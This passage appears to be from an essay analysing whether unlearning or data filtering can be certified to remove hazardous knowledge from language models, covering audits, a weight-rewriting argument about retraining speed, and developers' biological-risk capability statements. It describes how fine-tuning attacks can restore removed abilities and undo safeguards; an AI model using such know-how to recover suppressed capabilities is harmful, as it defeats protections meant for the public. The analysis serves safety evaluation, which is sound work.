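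They tried this on a small image classifier and a small model that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. On the image classifier, methods with a valid proof passed, and their lower limits were close to zero. Gradient ascent and plain retraining on the retain set, which have no proof, had limits of about 80. The worst result, 142.5, came from a method whose proof is correct but assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The same method's limit was only 10 when the forget set came mostly from different categories of picture than the retain set, so a result for one forget set doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

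A low limit is much weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a high limit is that it remains. Gradient ascent has no guarantee, yet its limit on the Shakespeare model was 0.17. One certified method also had a limit near zero when its claimed $\varepsilon$ was 100,000, which could mean that the method removes far more than its proof guarantees or that the audit missed what was left. On simple convex problems the measured limits were much closer to the claimed values, so the audit works in some settings.

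For each method without a valid proof, the audit took 60 rounds of training and unlearning. That is practical for a small image classifier, but no one will train a commercial language model 60 times to check how well unlearning works.

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose evidence that is easier to produce, which a language model provider could show a user who has requested a deletion. They measure how much less probable a text becomes after unlearning, and call a method auditable if the drop clearly distinguishes the data to be deleted from the data retained. None of the eleven methods they tested was auditable while also forgetting thoroughly, preserving other knowledge and hiding from outsiders which data the provider had removed.

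Their remedy first trains the unlearned model to widen the drop. The system then drafts its answers with the original model and discards any draft that the audit would flag. This improves the scores a great deal, but the original model is still there behind the filter, with all its knowledge intact. Such evidence can show that the system now behaves differently on the requested data, but not that the information is gone, and it would be no use for an open-weight release.

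### Same behavior, different response to training

Rosati and colleagues' main result is that even if an auditor could prove that a model has zero mutual information with the answers, that wouldn't put a lower limit on how long retraining takes.

Two models can behave identically but respond differently to training. For example, a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, might output $abx$. Setting $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ gives $6x$, and so does setting $a = 6$ and $b = 1$. But raising $a$ by 0.1 adds $0.3x$ to the output in the first case and $0.1x$ in the second. Training makes small changes like this, so it changes the two models' outputs at different rates.

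The same thing happens when the output is zero and so carries no information about the answer. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one training step can teach the model to repeat its input. With both weights at zero, a small change to either weight alone has no effect on the output, so ordinary training never starts.

The argument against a certificate based on mutual information then takes four steps:

1. Suppose the certificate promises that any model with zero information needs at least $T$ training steps to recover.
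2. The promise has to hold for every such model, including the ones that respond fastest to training.
3. At least one of them recovers in a single step.
4. $T$ therefore can't be greater than 1, and the certificate promises nothing.

A model can also hold the same amount of information while recovery becomes slower. For example, a model might have one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each training answer. One dangerous example has a random answer of +1 or −1, and every other example has the answer 0. If the dangerous example comes last, the weight ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If ten others follow it, the weight ends at about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The sign gives the answer, so the weight holds one full bit in both cases. But the smaller weight is further from the right answer and can take longer to retrain. Rosati and colleagues saw a similar trend in a language model with 160 million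 parameters, which tended to recover faster when the target data had come later in training.

### The challenge to *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues then applied this reasoning to the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote some of each model's weights without changing its outputs, and trained every version on some of WMDP's biology questions. The table gives accuracy after the same amount of training, averaged over three runs.

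| Model | Questions it trained on | Questions it hadn't seen |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

With the original weights, filtering seems to slow learning. Rewriting the filtered model's weights closes the gap on the questions it trained on. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights makes it do slightly worse than the original filtered model on unseen questions. Rosati and colleagues say that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights happened to represent the model.

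That goes further than these results support. The main comparison is between a sped-up filtered model and an unfiltered model that wasn't sped up. By the paper's own argument, a certificate is only as good as the fastest version of a model, so the comparison should be between the fastest filtered version and the fastest unfiltered one.

Accuracy on the training questions also reflects how fast a model absorbs the answers it is given, so it is weak evidence of what the model knew beforehand. On unseen questions, the faster filtered model still scored 6 points below the original unfiltered one, though with three runs each this could be chance. Some of its 54% may also come from tricks such as picking the longest answer, which work less well on the harder tests in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* also retrained its models on research papers rather than test questions.

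The challenge does undermine a common reading of such results. A statement like "the model withstood 10,000 steps of retraining" describes one training method applied to one version of the weights, and someone else may find a faster combination. Rosati and colleagues are more measured in their discussion and accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attacker down.

A claim that knowledge can't easily be recovered must therefore state how much retraining it holds for. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful retraining sufficiently difficult. A certificate would have to specify which training methods it covers and prove a limit on how much progress each can make throughout retraining, not just at the first step.

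### How developers word their claims

Developers of the most advanced models rarely say that knowledge is absent. In their safety reports, they mostly make claims about performance, often saying what they could or couldn't rule out.

Anthropic added stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 was such a model but "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had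 tested before.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the report, describes a policy of applying stricter protections if a model reaches a threshold or if the company hasn't yet established that the model is sufficiently far below it. This is a sensible way to handle a claim that nobody can prove, because the company assumes the ability is present until it has good evidence otherwise and so doesn't need to certify absence.

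Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes this threshold, and treats it as though it does as a precaution. CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of this threshold "with some uncertainty". It had called the same judgment about an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, "much less clear" than for previous models.

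Written tests couldn't have supported the CB-2 judgment, because the model does too well on them. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.221. The case rests mainly on assessments by people who worked with the model and found its ideas unoriginal and its judgment poor. No expert rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's, and the biologists' median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Refusals complicated the testing, even though Anthropic ran many of the tests on an earlier version without the usual safety training. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed.

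Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the next version, Mythos 5.2, also falls short of CB-2, but he complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher score would have changed the decision. This is a weakness because, without a stated cutoff, an auditor can't say in advance which result would refute the judgment, as they can with the 300-question test.

These models also show that a developer's assurances can fall far short of claiming that knowledge is absent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Any biology knowledge in Mythos is therefore also in Fable's weights. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. This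 arrangement works only as long as Anthropic keeps the weights private.

It is much easier to claim that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, and a few successful demonstrations can support a finding like that. Notebookcheck reports that the company rates the same model High, one level below Critical, for biological and chemical risk. That rating includes a claim about what the model can't do, so all the difficulties described above apply to it.

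### Whether premise 5 depends on density

Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument is that no auditor can honestly sign a statement that the knowledge is gone. The premise is right about unqualified statements for any capable model that people can retrain. Nobody has a complete list of dangerous facts or a way to question a model that draws out everything it contains, and nobody can test every method of retraining.

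An auditor can still sign narrower statements. For example, an auditor might state that the developer's filter removed an estimated 98% of documents of a certain kind before training, that the model recalls at most 1% of a specified list of facts when prompted in a specified way, or that a specified set of retraining attacks failed within a specified budget. Each statement is worth signing because evidence could show it to be false.

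The premise also doesn't follow from the four before it, as it is supposed to, because they describe the difficulty of searching or editing a model that already holds the knowledge. A developer who keeps a fact out of the training data avoids that difficulty, but then has to show that the filter worked, which means checking the documents.

Density matters little for certifying that knowledge is absent. If models stored facts at a tenth of the measured density, or 0.2 bits per parameter, the limit from 300 questions would be the same. Most proofs of certified unlearning would still require a convex loss, and Rosati and colleagues' one-weight model, which stores nothing, would still recover in one step. Only the argument from size would get stronger, and it would still fall far short, because a model with 7 billion parameters would have room for 1,400 times the million-bit list.
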